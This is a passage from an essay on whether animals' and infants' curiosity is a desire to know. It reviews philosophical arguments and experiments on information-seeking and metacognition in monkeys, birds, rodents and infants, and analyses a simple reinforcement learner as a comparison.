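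Haziza uses this weakness to propose that an agent can have mental states with a given content, whatever concepts it has or lacks, if it can consistently detect whether that content is true and, when it isn't, acts in a way that reliably makes it true. He points out that both sides already accept that a curious animal can do this with knowledge. Carruthers himself allowed in 2018 that such animals can monitor their own states of knowledge and respond appropriately to ignorance. A cat that starts investigating when it doesn't know what made a noise, and stops when it has found out, must somehow be able to tell whether it knows. Haziza concludes that the cat can desire to know.

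*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* compares curiosity with hunger, and the best answer to Haziza applies that comparison to his test. A hungry animal detects that it is short of nutrients and reliably ends the shortage, so by Haziza's test it can have mental states about nutrients, yet its hunger need not be about them. Haziza could accept this, because his test concerns which states an animal can have and doesn't imply that its hunger is one of them. But then the test doesn't imply that a cat's curiosity is a desire to know, either. It removes an objection to that claim, and the argument for it has to come from the evidence about how we describe people.

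The test also doesn't easily distinguish knowledge from the other effects of an animal's investigating. When the rat digs in its bedding, it learns what is there, the bedding stops smelling strange, and its nose is now under the shavings. The rat can presumably detect all three effects, and its digging reliably produces them. The test is therefore consistent with a desire to know, a desire for familiar smells, and a desire to have its nose in the bedding.

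One of Haziza's arguments suggests how to separate them. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb accepts that curiosity is a desire that only knowledge satisfies, but holds that its content is just a question, with no mention of knowing. Haziza replies that Ann might desire to *know* what Bob is doing or to *see* what he is doing. Both desires concern the same question, but only the first would end if Bob told her over the telephone, so they are different desires. If the content of each were just the question, their contents would be the same.

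If the cat stops investigating as soon as it has identified the source of the noise, whether by sight, smell or hearing, then its goal is better described as finding out than as looking or sniffing. This would be evidence for Haziza's view, but not conclusive evidence, because the cat might have separate urges to look, sniff and listen that all fade when the same ignorance signal fades.

The third premise therefore doesn't refute every version of the desire-to-know account. If the first two premises hold for some animal, the argument is strong against the demanding reading, on which a curious creature has an inner symbol for knowing. It is much weaker against Haziza's reading, which requires only detection and reliable action. However, that reading is very close to the basic view. On both views, the cat has a signal that responds to its ignorance, and it acts until the signal fades. The views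 differ on whether this makes knowledge part of what the cat wants.

### Denying that the animals are curious

Defenders of the demanding reading can reject the first premise and say that only creatures that can think about knowledge are curious, and that rats and infants show something else. Metcalfe and colleagues hold a softer version of this view. They accept that animals without metacognition can have "perceptual" curiosity (a term from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne) or exploratory curiosity, but reserve epistemic curiosity for creatures that can reflect on what they know.

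This is consistent and has some merit. A rat running through a new maze may not be looking for anything in particular, while a person who can't remember an actor's name wants exactly one fact. But looking for something specific is different from thinking about one's own knowledge. A monkey that looks up to see which of two others will win a fight wants a particular answer, but that doesn't settle whether the monkey represents itself as lacking that answer.

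If animals are not curious, some other state must explain what they do. Young rats placed in a new maze run up and down the corridors, sniff in the corners, and build up a map of the place. Whatever drives them starts when things are unfamiliar, leads them to investigate, and weakens as they learn. If the same state exists in people, which seems likely given how early infants begin to explore, it would already explain much of what we call human curiosity. "Curiosity" would then name an extra desire that adults sometimes have as well, and psychologists would still need a theory of the underlying state. Infants would also investigate the world for months or years before they were curious about anything. Someone who denies that animals are curious can accept all this, but the dispute is then largely about which of the two states to call curiosity.

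### The simple learner on both readings

On the demanding reading, the simple learner is not curious, because nothing in it represents knowing or not knowing. It also isn't clear what the learner could be curious about. The obvious candidate is the question of what is behind door B, but the learner can't store an answer to that question, so it would never know the answer, however often it went through the door.

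Haziza's looser reading doesn't require a concept of knowledge, so the learner has a better chance of meeting it. The learner would have to detect whether it has some piece of knowledge and, when it doesn't, act in a way that reliably gets it. We can help it by choosing a question it can answer, such as how much reward door B brings. The value of door B in the table is an estimate of that reward.

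The learner still fails to detect that it lacks the answer, because its starting value of 0 for door B is the same value it would have if it had tried the door many times and found it worthless. It also fails to act in the right way, since it keeps to the familiar door until it happens to pick door B at random. High starting values would lead it to try door B as though it had noticed its ignorance, but it still would not have detected that ignorance.

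The visit counts come closer to detecting ignorance, but they measure visits rather than learning, and a low count can't cause the learner to go anywhere new.

The refined formula adds another difficulty. A person can remain curious about the deadly box while leaving it shut because her wish to live is stronger. Suppose room B gives the learner an outside reward of −5 along with its first novelty bonus of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of door B falls from 0 to −2, and the learner then avoids the door except by chance. The table combines the bonus and the outside reward into a single number for the door, so the learner, unlike the person, has no separate pull towards the room that its other rewards could outweigh.

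## Do animals and infants seek information for its own sake?

The argument from metacognition starts from the premise that some animals and infants are curious. As Haziza pointed out, people calling cats curious is only weak evidence for this, so better evidence has to come from how animals and infants behave.

Animals certainly explore. Rats learn the layout of mazes that contain no food and prefer to spend time in the parts they know least. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animal curiosity, that monkeys work at mechanical puzzles over many days without reward. Octopuses handle and probe unfamiliar objects. Honeybees make exploratory flights around the hive before they begin to forage. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes them as building a crude map of the landscape that they use later. Bumblebees can learn to solve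 a new problem by watching another bee do it.

This is weak evidence for the premise, because exploration is usually useful. A bee that knows the landscape, for example, will bring home more nectar. Animals might therefore gather useful information without valuing the information itself. Psychologists call what the rats learn in a maze without food "latent learning", and often treat it as passive. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, argue that it comes from an active search for information, motivated by curiosity. They may be right, but an animal would also learn the maze if it simply moved around more in unfamiliar places.

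A better test is to offer an animal information that it can't use. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, describe an early version by the psychologist Wyckoff. His pigeons pecked at a white key, which brought food every thirty seconds during some periods and no food during others. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red when food was available and green when it wasn't, but didn't bring more food. The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal. But a pigeon that saw green could have stopped pecking to save effort, so the information was not completely useless.

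### Monkeys that pay to find out

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus macaques a choice in which such benefits were less likely. A monkey chose by looking at one of two coloured targets, and a few seconds later received either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). Both sizes were equally likely whatever the monkey chose. One colour produced a cue that showed which drink was coming, with a cross for the large one and a wave pattern for the small one. The other colour produced the same two shapes at random. On two-thirds of the trials only one colour was available, which kept the monkeys familiar with both.

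Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%.

Perhaps the monkeys enjoyed the water more when they could prepare for it, such as by tensing their cheeks. To test this, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second cue that always showed the size of the drink, whichever colour the monkey had chosen. It stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, which the researchers considered long enough for the monkey to prepare. The monkeys could now choose only whether to find out immediately or about two seconds later. Both still chose to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match, so they did not simply prefer one colour.

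The experimenters also recorded from 47 neurons that they believed released dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected. Earlier work had shown that they respond this way to water, and many of them also responded to the target that signaled upcoming information. In the monkey whose choices varied, the response was stronger in the sessions where it chose information more often. This monkey's brain seems to have valued information in something like the way it valued water.

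Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to see the result of a gamble early, even though they would have lost none by waiting. Their preference for information therefore did not disappear when it reduced their reward. According to the University of Rochester, where some of the team worked, the monkeys accepted an informative gamble with winnings up to 25% lower, and were keener on information when the stakes were higher.

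In these experiments the information is always about a reward that the animal is about to get. Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, point out that the preference could therefore be a by-product of ordinary reward learning. They propose three conditions for calling an animal curious:

- It gives up some reward to get information.
- The information brings no immediate benefit.
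- The amount it will pay depends on how much information is on offer.

In one experiment, macaques gave up fluid to see what they would have won from the option they had not chosen, although it was too late to win it. They gave up more when the rejected option had a higher entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A gamble with two equally likely results has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas one with chances of 90% and 10% has about 0.47 bits.

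This is probably the best evidence that any animal wants information for its own sake, but a later study failed to find the same thing. Haseltine (2023), in *For the Sake of Curiosity*, offered counterfactual information to rhesus macaques, capuchin monkeys and people, and only the people chose it more often than chance. The difference might come from the task or the animals' training. In another study, *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, capuchins placed objects on a machine that had earlier produced grapes, but sometimes lost interest when no grape came.

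### Birds, rodents and fish

Birds give up far more reward for useless information than monkeys have been shown to. Pigeons and starlings choose an informative option even when it brings 80% less food, which is like preferring a 10% chance of a meal to a 50% chance. Rats give up at least 20% of their food for information, but unlike the birds, they stop choosing it when they would lose a lot of food.

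Jennifer Bussell and colleagues have found a similar preference in mice. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the mice would give something up to learn about a coming event. They also chose information more often when they had to wait longer for their drink. About 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps animals make decisions, changed their activity when a mouse expected information, and the pattern differed from the one for the amount of water it expected.

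Goldfish learned how the two options worked but did not prefer the informative one. Ajuwon and colleagues knew of no data from any invertebrate when they wrote their 2024 review. They suggest testing cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago.

Starlings give up a larger share of their reward for information than monkeys do, but this is weak evidence that they are more curious. A hungry bird that gives up four-fifths of its food for information it cannot use may be making a mistake or seeking something other than information.

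### Wanting good news

The oldest rival explanation is conditioned reinforcement. A sound or picture that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in its own right, as the sound of a treat bag does to a dog. The informative option sometimes produces a signal for food, so the animal may choose it to get that signal rather than to reduce its own uncertainty.

By the same reasoning, the signal for no food should become unpleasant. If it repelled the animal as much as the signal for food attracted it, the two effects would cancel. The explanation therefore requires the signal for food to have the larger effect. This is plausible, since standard theories of learning assume that animals learn more from an outcome than from its absence.

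Ajuwon and colleagues tested this on 24 rats by removing one signal at a time. Each rat chose between two levers, and either lever brought sugar pellets half the time, after a fixed wait. In one version, the informative lever produced one sound if food was coming and another if it was not. In a second version, a sound meant food and silence meant no food. In a third, a sound meant no food and silence meant food. If the rats only wanted a signal for food, they should have had little reason to choose the informative lever in the third version.

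They came to prefer it in every version, but took longer when the only sound signalled bad news, so signals for food seem to matter more.

The experiment doesn't rule out conditioned reinforcement altogether. When a sound always means "no food", its absence reliably means "food", so the rats could have learned to like the silence. Silence is harder to notice than a tone, which would explain why they learned slowly. Any experiment with only two possible outcomes has this problem, because if a signal reliably marks one outcome, its absence marks the other. The rats' behaviour could come from an elaborate version of conditioned reinforcement, or from conditioned reinforcement combined with a desire to reduce uncertainty.

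Pigeons' behaviour fits the good-news explanation better. Several experiments found that pigeons stop working for information when the only signal they can get is bad news. A person who reads only the favourable reviews of her book behaves similarly, and we would hardly call her curious about what the critics thought. An animal that wants to reduce its uncertainty should also value information most when the outcomes are equally likely. One study found that pigeons' preference for information grows with uncertainty, but another did not.

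The goldfish result is evidence against the good-news explanation, at least as an account of every species. Fish learn by conditioning, so the goldfish should have shown the preference if conditioning were always enough to produce it. However, good news may not outweigh bad news for a goldfish, and the experiment doesn't exclude this.

### Enjoying the wait

People often enjoy looking forward to a holiday, and an animal that knows a large reward is coming, such as a drink, may enjoy looking forward to it throughout the wait. *The value of what's to come*, a brain-imaging study of people, reports that activity in the front of the brain followed the pleasure of anticipation over time, separately from the expected size of the reward.

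Savouring explains several results that look like signs of curiosity. The monkeys may have wanted information immediately because it gave them two more seconds of pleasant anticipation. The mice would gain more from information when the wait was longer, and the monkeys would have more to savour when the stakes were higher. The same results would follow if uncertainty were unpleasant, and more unpleasant when it lasted longer or the stakes were higher. Savouring, like conditioned reinforcement, works as an explanation only if the pleasure of good news is greater than the disappointment of bad news.

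Savouring can't easily explain why a monkey would give up some reward to see what it might have won, because the monkey can't look forward to a drink it has already missed. So it matters a lot whether the counterfactual result is reliable.

### Foraging habits in the wrong place

Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the starling experiments, think the birds' behaviour makes sense in the wild, where a starling that learns early that a hunt will fail can give up and look elsewhere. In the laboratory it has to wait until the trial ends, but it may still choose as if bad news allowed it to leave.

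Some simple numbers show how this could produce such an expensive preference. Suppose every trial has a ten-second wait, the informative option brings food 10% of the time, and the other option brings it 50% of the time. A bird that chooses the uninformative option waits twenty seconds for each meal on average. The informative option really costs it a hundred seconds per meal. But if the bird disregards the time that follows bad news, as though it had left, only the ten seconds before each successful meal count, and the informative option looks twice as good as the other. (This leaves out the time between trials.)

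There is some evidence that animals do lose interest after bad news. Smith and Beran gave rhesus and capuchin monkeys a way to shorten the wait before an outcome, and they generally used it unless a cue had signalled a loss. The foraging explanation also predicted some later results in pigeons, although the original version couldn't explain why rats stop choosing information when they have to give up a lot to get it.

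Unlike the others, this explanation is mainly about why the preference evolved, so it could be true even if a starling now wants to know what is coming. But it does show that an animal can make these choices by comparing amounts of food and waiting time, without valuing information.

The evidence that animals seek information for its own sake is strongest for the rhesus macaque, as Ajuwon and colleagues also conclude in their review. It is less clear for rats, which suit the argument from metacognition better than monkeys do.

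### Infants

Infants are too young for most choice experiments, so researchers usually measure where they look and for how long. In 2012, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of events on a screen. They used a statistical model to estimate how surprising each event was, given the events before it. A standard measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the event's probability, so an event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. The infants were more likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising events than from those in between.

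Infants tend to watch moderately surprising events longest, whereas a simple preference for novelty would favor the most surprising ones. One explanation is that infants prefer material they can learn from, since a predictable sequence has nothing new in it and a chaotic one has no pattern to find. But infants might also look away from a very surprising event just because they can't make sense of it, without any interest in learning.

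In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues more directly tested the link with learning. They estimated how much an infant could learn from each sequence about where the next picture would appear. Infants looked longer at the sequences from which they were learning faster. This is more consistent with a motive to learn than with a simple attraction to new things, although the infants gave up very little by looking.

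In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds a toy that seemed either to pass through a solid wall or to float in the air. The infants then explored that toy more than a new one, so novelty alone doesn't explain their preference. Those who had seen the toy pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. The infants behaved as though they were testing the property that had surprised them, but the strange event may just have drawn their attention to that property and made them more likely to bang or drop the toy.

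In the largest of these studies, Poli and colleagues studied curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, according to the abstract in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). They then built the same mechanisms into recurrent neural networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. The networks chose what to practise from 20 cognitive tasks, under physical constraints resembling a brain's. After training, their structure resembled that of the adult brain, and they could combine what they had learned to deal with new cases.

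Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity is both a cause and a result of complex brains. If so, some form of curiosity must come before the more complex abilities it helps build, which fits the basic view. But the networks are evidence for this only if the way they choose tasks counts as curiosity, which is part of the philosophical dispute. MindBlog also cautions that networks that reproduce some features of the brain don't show that infant brains develop by the same method.

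The evidence that infants are curious comes from attention and play. No infant in these experiments had to give anything up for information, and the evidence would be more convincing if someone could show that infants will do so. Researchers also know almost nothing about how the preference for useless information develops as an animal grows up.

### The simple learner in the monkeys' task

If the simple learner faced the same choice as the two macaques, with water as its outside reward, it would probably not prefer the informative colour, because both colours lead to the same amount of water on average.

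The novelty bonus wouldn't sustain a preference for the informative colour. Over ten sessions of about 450 trials each, a learner that picks the informative colour whenever it has the choice would see each informative cue about 1,500 times and each random cue about 750 times. With β at 1, the bonus would then be only about 0.026 for an informative cue and 0.037 for a random one, which is larger because the learner has chosen the random colour less often. The monkeys kept choosing the informative colour although they knew all the cues well.

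This is an inference from the learner's rules, not an experimental result, but Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka make a similar point about standard models of reward learning. Those models may explore unfamiliar actions, but they assign no value to informative cues. Models that use TD(λ), a popular method, even avoid advance information.

The extra reward can reproduce the monkeys' preference only if it depends on something that happens afresh on every trial. The table compares four possible rewards, with the large drink worth 1 and the small one worth 0. Rewards are assumed to lose 10% of their value for each second of delay, and the water is assumed to arrive 2.25 seconds after the cue.

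| What earns the extra reward | Informative colour | Random colour |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar cue, after ten sessions | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Any surprising event, 1 point per bit | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Learning the size of the drink, 1 point per bit | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| A cue that predicts water, scored as the square of the expected amount | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A reward for surprise would favour the wrong colour, the one followed by random cues. The shape of the cue is unpredictable with either colour, but after a random cue the water is also a surprise.

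A reward for learning the size of the drink would work. Every trial begins with 1 bit of uncertainty, however familiar the cues are, so the reward would not fade with experience. The learner would get it with either colour, but sooner with the informative one, because with the other it learns the size only when the water arrives. A small penalty for every second of uncertainty would have the same effect. Either way, the learner would need to track probabilities. At present it stores only an average, and an average of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed half-sized drink or an even chance of a large one.

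Rewarding the learner for the square of the expected water would also work, and the learner wouldn't need to keep any record of uncertainty. This reward makes a promising cue count for more than a disappointing one, as the good-news explanation requires. A learner with this reward might choose the informative colour as reliably as the monkeys did, without anything like a desire for information.

Wang and Hayden's task could distinguish this learner from one that values information more generally. Seeing how much water a rejected gamble would have given doesn't predict any water to come, so the squared reward would be zero, and so would a reward for learning the size of the coming drink. To give up water to see the rejected gamble's outcome, as their macaques did, the learner would need a reward for learning outcomes, including those that no longer affected what it would get.

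## Do animals and infants represent that they do not know?

The second premise of the argument from metacognition is that the curious animals and infants cannot represent knowledge. If some of them can represent that they don't know where the food is, their curiosity might be a desire to know. Psychologists have tested this by giving animals and infants a way to act on their ignorance, such as skipping a test or asking for help. Several species act sensibly in these experiments, but a creature's ignorance can change its behavior even if the creature doesn't represent that ignorance, as happened with the man on the stairs.

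### Declining a hard trial

In an *opt-out task*, an animal can either answer a question or decline it. The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues gave a rhesus macaque an opt-out task in which each trial showed a box of white dots at one of sixty densities. One response was correct for the thirty sparsest boxes and another for the thirty densest. The macaque got food for a correct answer and had to wait after a mistake. It could also skip to the next trial, with no food and no wait. Over about 3,000 trials, it skipped most often near the boundary between sparse and dense, where the task was hardest.

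Other experiments have used sounds, quantities and remembered lists. According to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, animals avoid exactly the trials on which they are most likely to make a mistake. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials to start using the response well, which is why researchers have not given great apes this exact task.

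Researchers usually require two things before they call a performance metacognitive:

- The animal declines more often as the task gets harder.
- It is more accurate on trials that it could have declined than on trials where it had to answer.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Suppose a monkey classifies boxes of one density correctly 60% of the time. If it declined half of those trials at random, it would still be right on 60% of the rest. To do better, it must decline the trials it would get wrong, so its choice has to depend on something that varies between showings of the same box. Macaques, a dolphin and rats have met both requirements. Pigeons decline more often when a test is harder, but they are no more accurate when they can decline than when they cannot.

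*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes two further experiments, which tested memory. In Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment, macaques saw a picture and later had to match it. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. They declined more often after longer delays, and when they chose to take the test, they did well even after long delays. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, macaques saw six pictures and then had to pick out the one that reappeared in a set of nine. After answering, they bet by touching one of two icons. One brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the riskier icon more often after right answers than after mistakes.

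### Passing the test by comparing rewards

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, showed that an animal could meet both requirements without monitoring itself. In their behavioural economic model, the animal perceives each stimulus with some error, then makes whichever response has the highest expected reward given how the stimulus seems.

They applied the model to an experiment in which rats judged whether a signal had lasted less or more than 4 seconds. A right answer earned a full reward, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining to answer always earned half the full reward. The likelier of two answers is right at least half the time, so choosing it earns at least half the full reward on average, and a rat that only maximised its food would never gain by declining.

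Many animals, however, prefer a certain amount of food to a gamble with the same average. The model represents this by giving a reward of size A a subjective value of A^c, where c is less than 1 for an animal that dislikes risk. The rat should then decline when

p A^c < (A/2)^c, which is the same as p < (1/2)^c

A c of 0.46 best matched the rats' choices, so the model declines whenever its chance of being right is below about 73%. The best-matching standard deviation for its perceptual error was 0.38 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what these two values imply if the signals are spread evenly on that scale between 2 and 8 seconds.

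| Actual length of the signal | Trials declined | Accuracy when it must answer | Accuracy when it could have declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 5.4 seconds | 40% | 79% | 89% |
| 6.6 seconds | 25% | 91% | 97% |
| 8.0 seconds | 13% | 97% | 99% |

The model declines more often as the signal gets closer to 4 seconds, and the option to decline makes it more accurate. Accuracy improves because the model sometimes registers a 4.4-second signal as 6 seconds, in which case it answers, and sometimes as 4 seconds, in which case it declines. It does this without estimating how good its own perception is on that trial. In one respect it did better than the rats, whose accuracy improved only on the hardest signals.

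The model fit memory tasks less well. Jozefowiez and colleagues treated forgetting as an error that grows with time. In their first version, the simulated animal declined tests more often as the delay grew and then less often, whereas real monkeys kept declining more. They fixed this by letting the simulated animal take account of the delay, so that it could learn that tests after a long delay seldom lead to a reward. One of Hampton's two monkeys may also have used the delay this way, since the chance to decline did not improve its accuracy.

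A good fit doesn't show that animals work like the model. The model's choices depend on two cut-off points: with the numbers above, it declines when a signal seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.2 seconds. An animal that monitored its confidence, and declined whenever it felt too unsure, could have the same cut-off points. It would then make the same choices as the model, so no amount of this kind of data could tell the two apart. The results support the claim that an animal can pass the test without metacognition. Jozefowiez and colleagues go further than their results allow when they say that Occam's razor almost compels us to conclude that animals lack it.

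### Delayed feedback and new tasks

The model relies on a history of rewards, so an obvious way to challenge it is to remove that history. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argue in *Animal metacognition* that associative mechanisms, which link stimuli and responses to the rewards that follow, explain some of the important results poorly.

One concern was that animals might choose the opt-out response because it had brought them food. The macaque still used it in the dot task, where it brought none. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, reply that rewarding the response doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, because even an animal with metacognition needs a reason to decline. If a quiz pays 100 dollars for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining, someone who knows that she doesn't know the answer should still guess.

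Delayed feedback is a stronger test. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) gave people and monkeys feedback only after each block of trials, and in a rearranged order. The monkeys could not easily tell which choice had led to which result, but they still declined the hardest trials.

But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model accounts for the main results of that experiment too. A learner could manage without feedback on each trial. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a mistake is worth −2 because of the wait, and declining is worth 0. Guessing between two answers is then worth −0.5 on average. If the learner sees only the total for each block, a block in which it guessed on one hard trial will total 0.5 less, on average, than a similar block in which it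 declined. A learner that credited every choice with the total for its block would eventually find this difference, but would need many more trials.

Transfer to new tasks is harder for such models to explain. Couchman and colleagues used different kinds of tasks, which removed many of the cues an animal could have carried from one to the next. The monkeys that learned to bet on their answers in a perceptual task could also bet sensibly in a memory task. Jozefowiez and colleagues admit that their model may have difficulty explaining this, because it can carry a response over only if the new stimuli resemble the old ones. They add that such a failure would be evidence against their model but not evidence for metacognition, since another model without metacognition might succeed.

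They are right that a failed model doesn't establish its rival, but other evidence also suggests that declining differs from an ordinary learned response. In 2013, Smith and his colleagues gave macaques a second task alongside the dot task. It disrupted their use of the opt-out response far more than their sparse and dense responses, perhaps because declining needs more attention or working memory. In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (2014), Basile, Schroeder and colleagues tested whether macaques could be relying on cues such as their own posture or a conflict between responses. They found no support for these explanations, and their results consistently favoured the view that the monkeys were monitoring their memories.

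### Uncertain, or aware of being uncertain?

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, agree that monkeys do more than repeat rewarded responses, but deny that the monkeys need metacognition. On their account, a monkey that faces a hard trial imagines what each response will lead to. Neither answer seems likely to bring food, and either may bring a wait, so skipping the trial looks better. The monkey's uncertainty makes the trial seem risky, but the monkey is thinking about responses and their results, not about being uncertain.

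This explanation fits the results from capuchin monkeys. At first they rarely used the opt-out response, and some researchers took this to mean that macaques have metacognition and capuchins lack it. Carruthers and a colleague suggested in 2012 that capuchins were simply less sensitive to risk, since a guess in the usual task is right half the time. In a later version, capuchins had to choose among six items, so a guess would be right only about one time in six, and they began to decline the trials they were likely to get wrong. This supports the risk account, although a capuchin that could sense its own uncertainty might also wait until mistakes were common before opting out.

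People behave much as macaques do in these tasks and say they declined because they felt unsure, which seems to favour metacognition. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are often wrong about what caused their choices. Someone may decline because she is uncertain, not because she notices that she is, even if she does notice it or works it out afterwards.

They also cite an experiment by Nicholson, Williams and others with autistic and non-autistic adults. Participants did an opt-out task like the monkeys' and a second task in which they reported their confidence. If both tasks used the same self-monitoring ability, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the opt-out task but were worse at judging their confidence. Confidence judgements were also related to how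 well people understood other minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* argues that if people can solve such tasks without metacognition, monkeys could be doing so too.

Carruthers and Williams concede that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition, one of which has nothing to do with understanding minds, but they see little reason to believe that this kind exists. Proust's account of procedural metacognition posits such a kind, and someone who accepts it would not be surprised that the two tasks gave different results.

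The risk account also explains performance on new tasks better than the behavioural economic model does, because a monkey can compare likely outcomes in a task it has never seen. But without feedback, it has to judge what is likely from something else, most obviously the strength of its own memory or perception. Defenders of animal metacognition can say that using the strength of a memory already counts as monitoring it. Carruthers and Williams answer that a monkey expects to succeed when it has a good memory of the picture and not otherwise. On their view, this requires no monitoring, because part of having a memory is acting differently from how one would act without it.

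This is convincing for the monkey that remembers nothing. It is less clearly right for a monkey that gives an answer and then bets on it, because that monkey has to respond to how good its memory is. Even this monkey, though, might bet according to how firmly it believes that *that picture was on the screen*, which is a thought about the picture rather than about its memory.

The argument from metacognition requires that monkeys cannot represent their own ignorance, and none of this proves that they can't. Carruthers and Williams offer a reason to think they can't. Human metacognition is not very accurate, develops late and varies between cultures. If our distant ancestors already had some of it, they argue, natural selection should have made it much better by now, given how useful it would be for learning and for living with others. One objection is that human arithmetic also develops late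 and depends on teaching, yet animals have a rough sense of number. They reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection has had little time to improve it. Their argument makes metacognition in monkeys less likely, but an early ability could have remained crude because crude monitoring was good enough.

### Looking before choosing

An animal can also deal with its ignorance by getting the missing information. In the *tubes task*, which Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced in 2001, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the animal, which can look inside the tubes before it chooses one. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), summarising this work in *Metacognition in Japanese macaques*, report that apes and macaques look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. Hampton, Zivin and Murray found this in 2004 with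 rhesus macaques. They put food in one of four opaque tubes at random and let the monkey choose only one.

Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, removed the effect of training by giving each of 120 monkeys a single trial. A person appeared to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to go to the right place. Monkeys whose view was blocked tended to go first to a central spot where they could look into both possible hiding places. The monkeys rarely went to the centre when they could learn nothing there.

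Rosati and Santos conclude that monkeys spontaneously use information about their own knowledge. Each monkey had only one trial, so it could not have learned during the experiment that looking helps. But these were free-ranging monkeys with years of experience finding food behind and under things. A monkey that remembers food on the left can go left, while one that remembers no location may look around out of habit. The lack of a memory would then affect the monkey's behavior without the monkey having to represent that lack.

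Apes and macaques also sometimes look when they have seen the food placed. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that some monkeys made fewer of these unnecessary looks when looking took more effort, and others looked more when the food was better. Only one monkey did both, and the group showed neither effect. Unnecessary looks are not evidence against metacognition, since people who know they have locked the door sometimes check it anyway, but they show that whether a monkey looks depends on more than whether it remembers where the food is.

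*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which is whether an animal's search suits the particular fact it is missing. An animal that looks only when it lacks information may be responding to uncertainty in general. If it also searches in a way that suits the missing fact, it may be aware of what it doesn't know, and the search would be better evidence that it wants a specific answer. However, an animal guided by the thought *where is the food?* would also look in the right places, and that thought is about the food rather than the animal's own ignorance.

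### Infants who point and ask

Infants can get information from adults long before they can say that they don't know something. Psychologists used to divide infants' pointing into demands for an object and attempts to share interest in one. *Growing Communicators* (2026) describes how researchers later added requests for information, and cites work by Katarina Begus and Victoria Southgate among others. In 2012, Begus and Southgate found that 16-month-olds pointed at new objects more often with an adult who had named familiar objects correctly than with one who had named them wrongly. If the infants had only wanted to share their interest, the adult's knowledge should not have mattered much, although they may simply have preferred the first adult's company.

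Younger infants seem to be selective too. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise report that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult, and only when they needed information. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds whose toy wouldn't work asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they, rather than the toy, were at fault.

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted the opt-out task for eighty 20-month-old infants. Each infant watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then pointed to a box. On some trials a curtain hid the boxes while the experimenter placed the toy, so the infant couldn't know where it was. Half the infants had learned in a training phase that they could ask their parent for help, while the other infants'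 parents did not respond.

When they pointed, infants who could ask for help chose the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Over all trials, they gave about the same proportion of right answers but fewer wrong ones, so they seem to have asked mainly when they would otherwise have made a mistake. The 21 infants who asked at least once in each condition asked more often when the curtain had hidden the toy and after longer delays. The result did not depend on a few very successful infants. But 14 of the 40 who had learned to ask never asked, and their accuracy was 56%, the same as the other group's.

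This is hard to explain by a long history of rewards, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and requests did not become more common as the session went on. Infants who could ask were also more accurate than those who could not (69% versus 57%) on trials where they had watched the toy go in, so they had not merely learned to ask when they saw the curtain.

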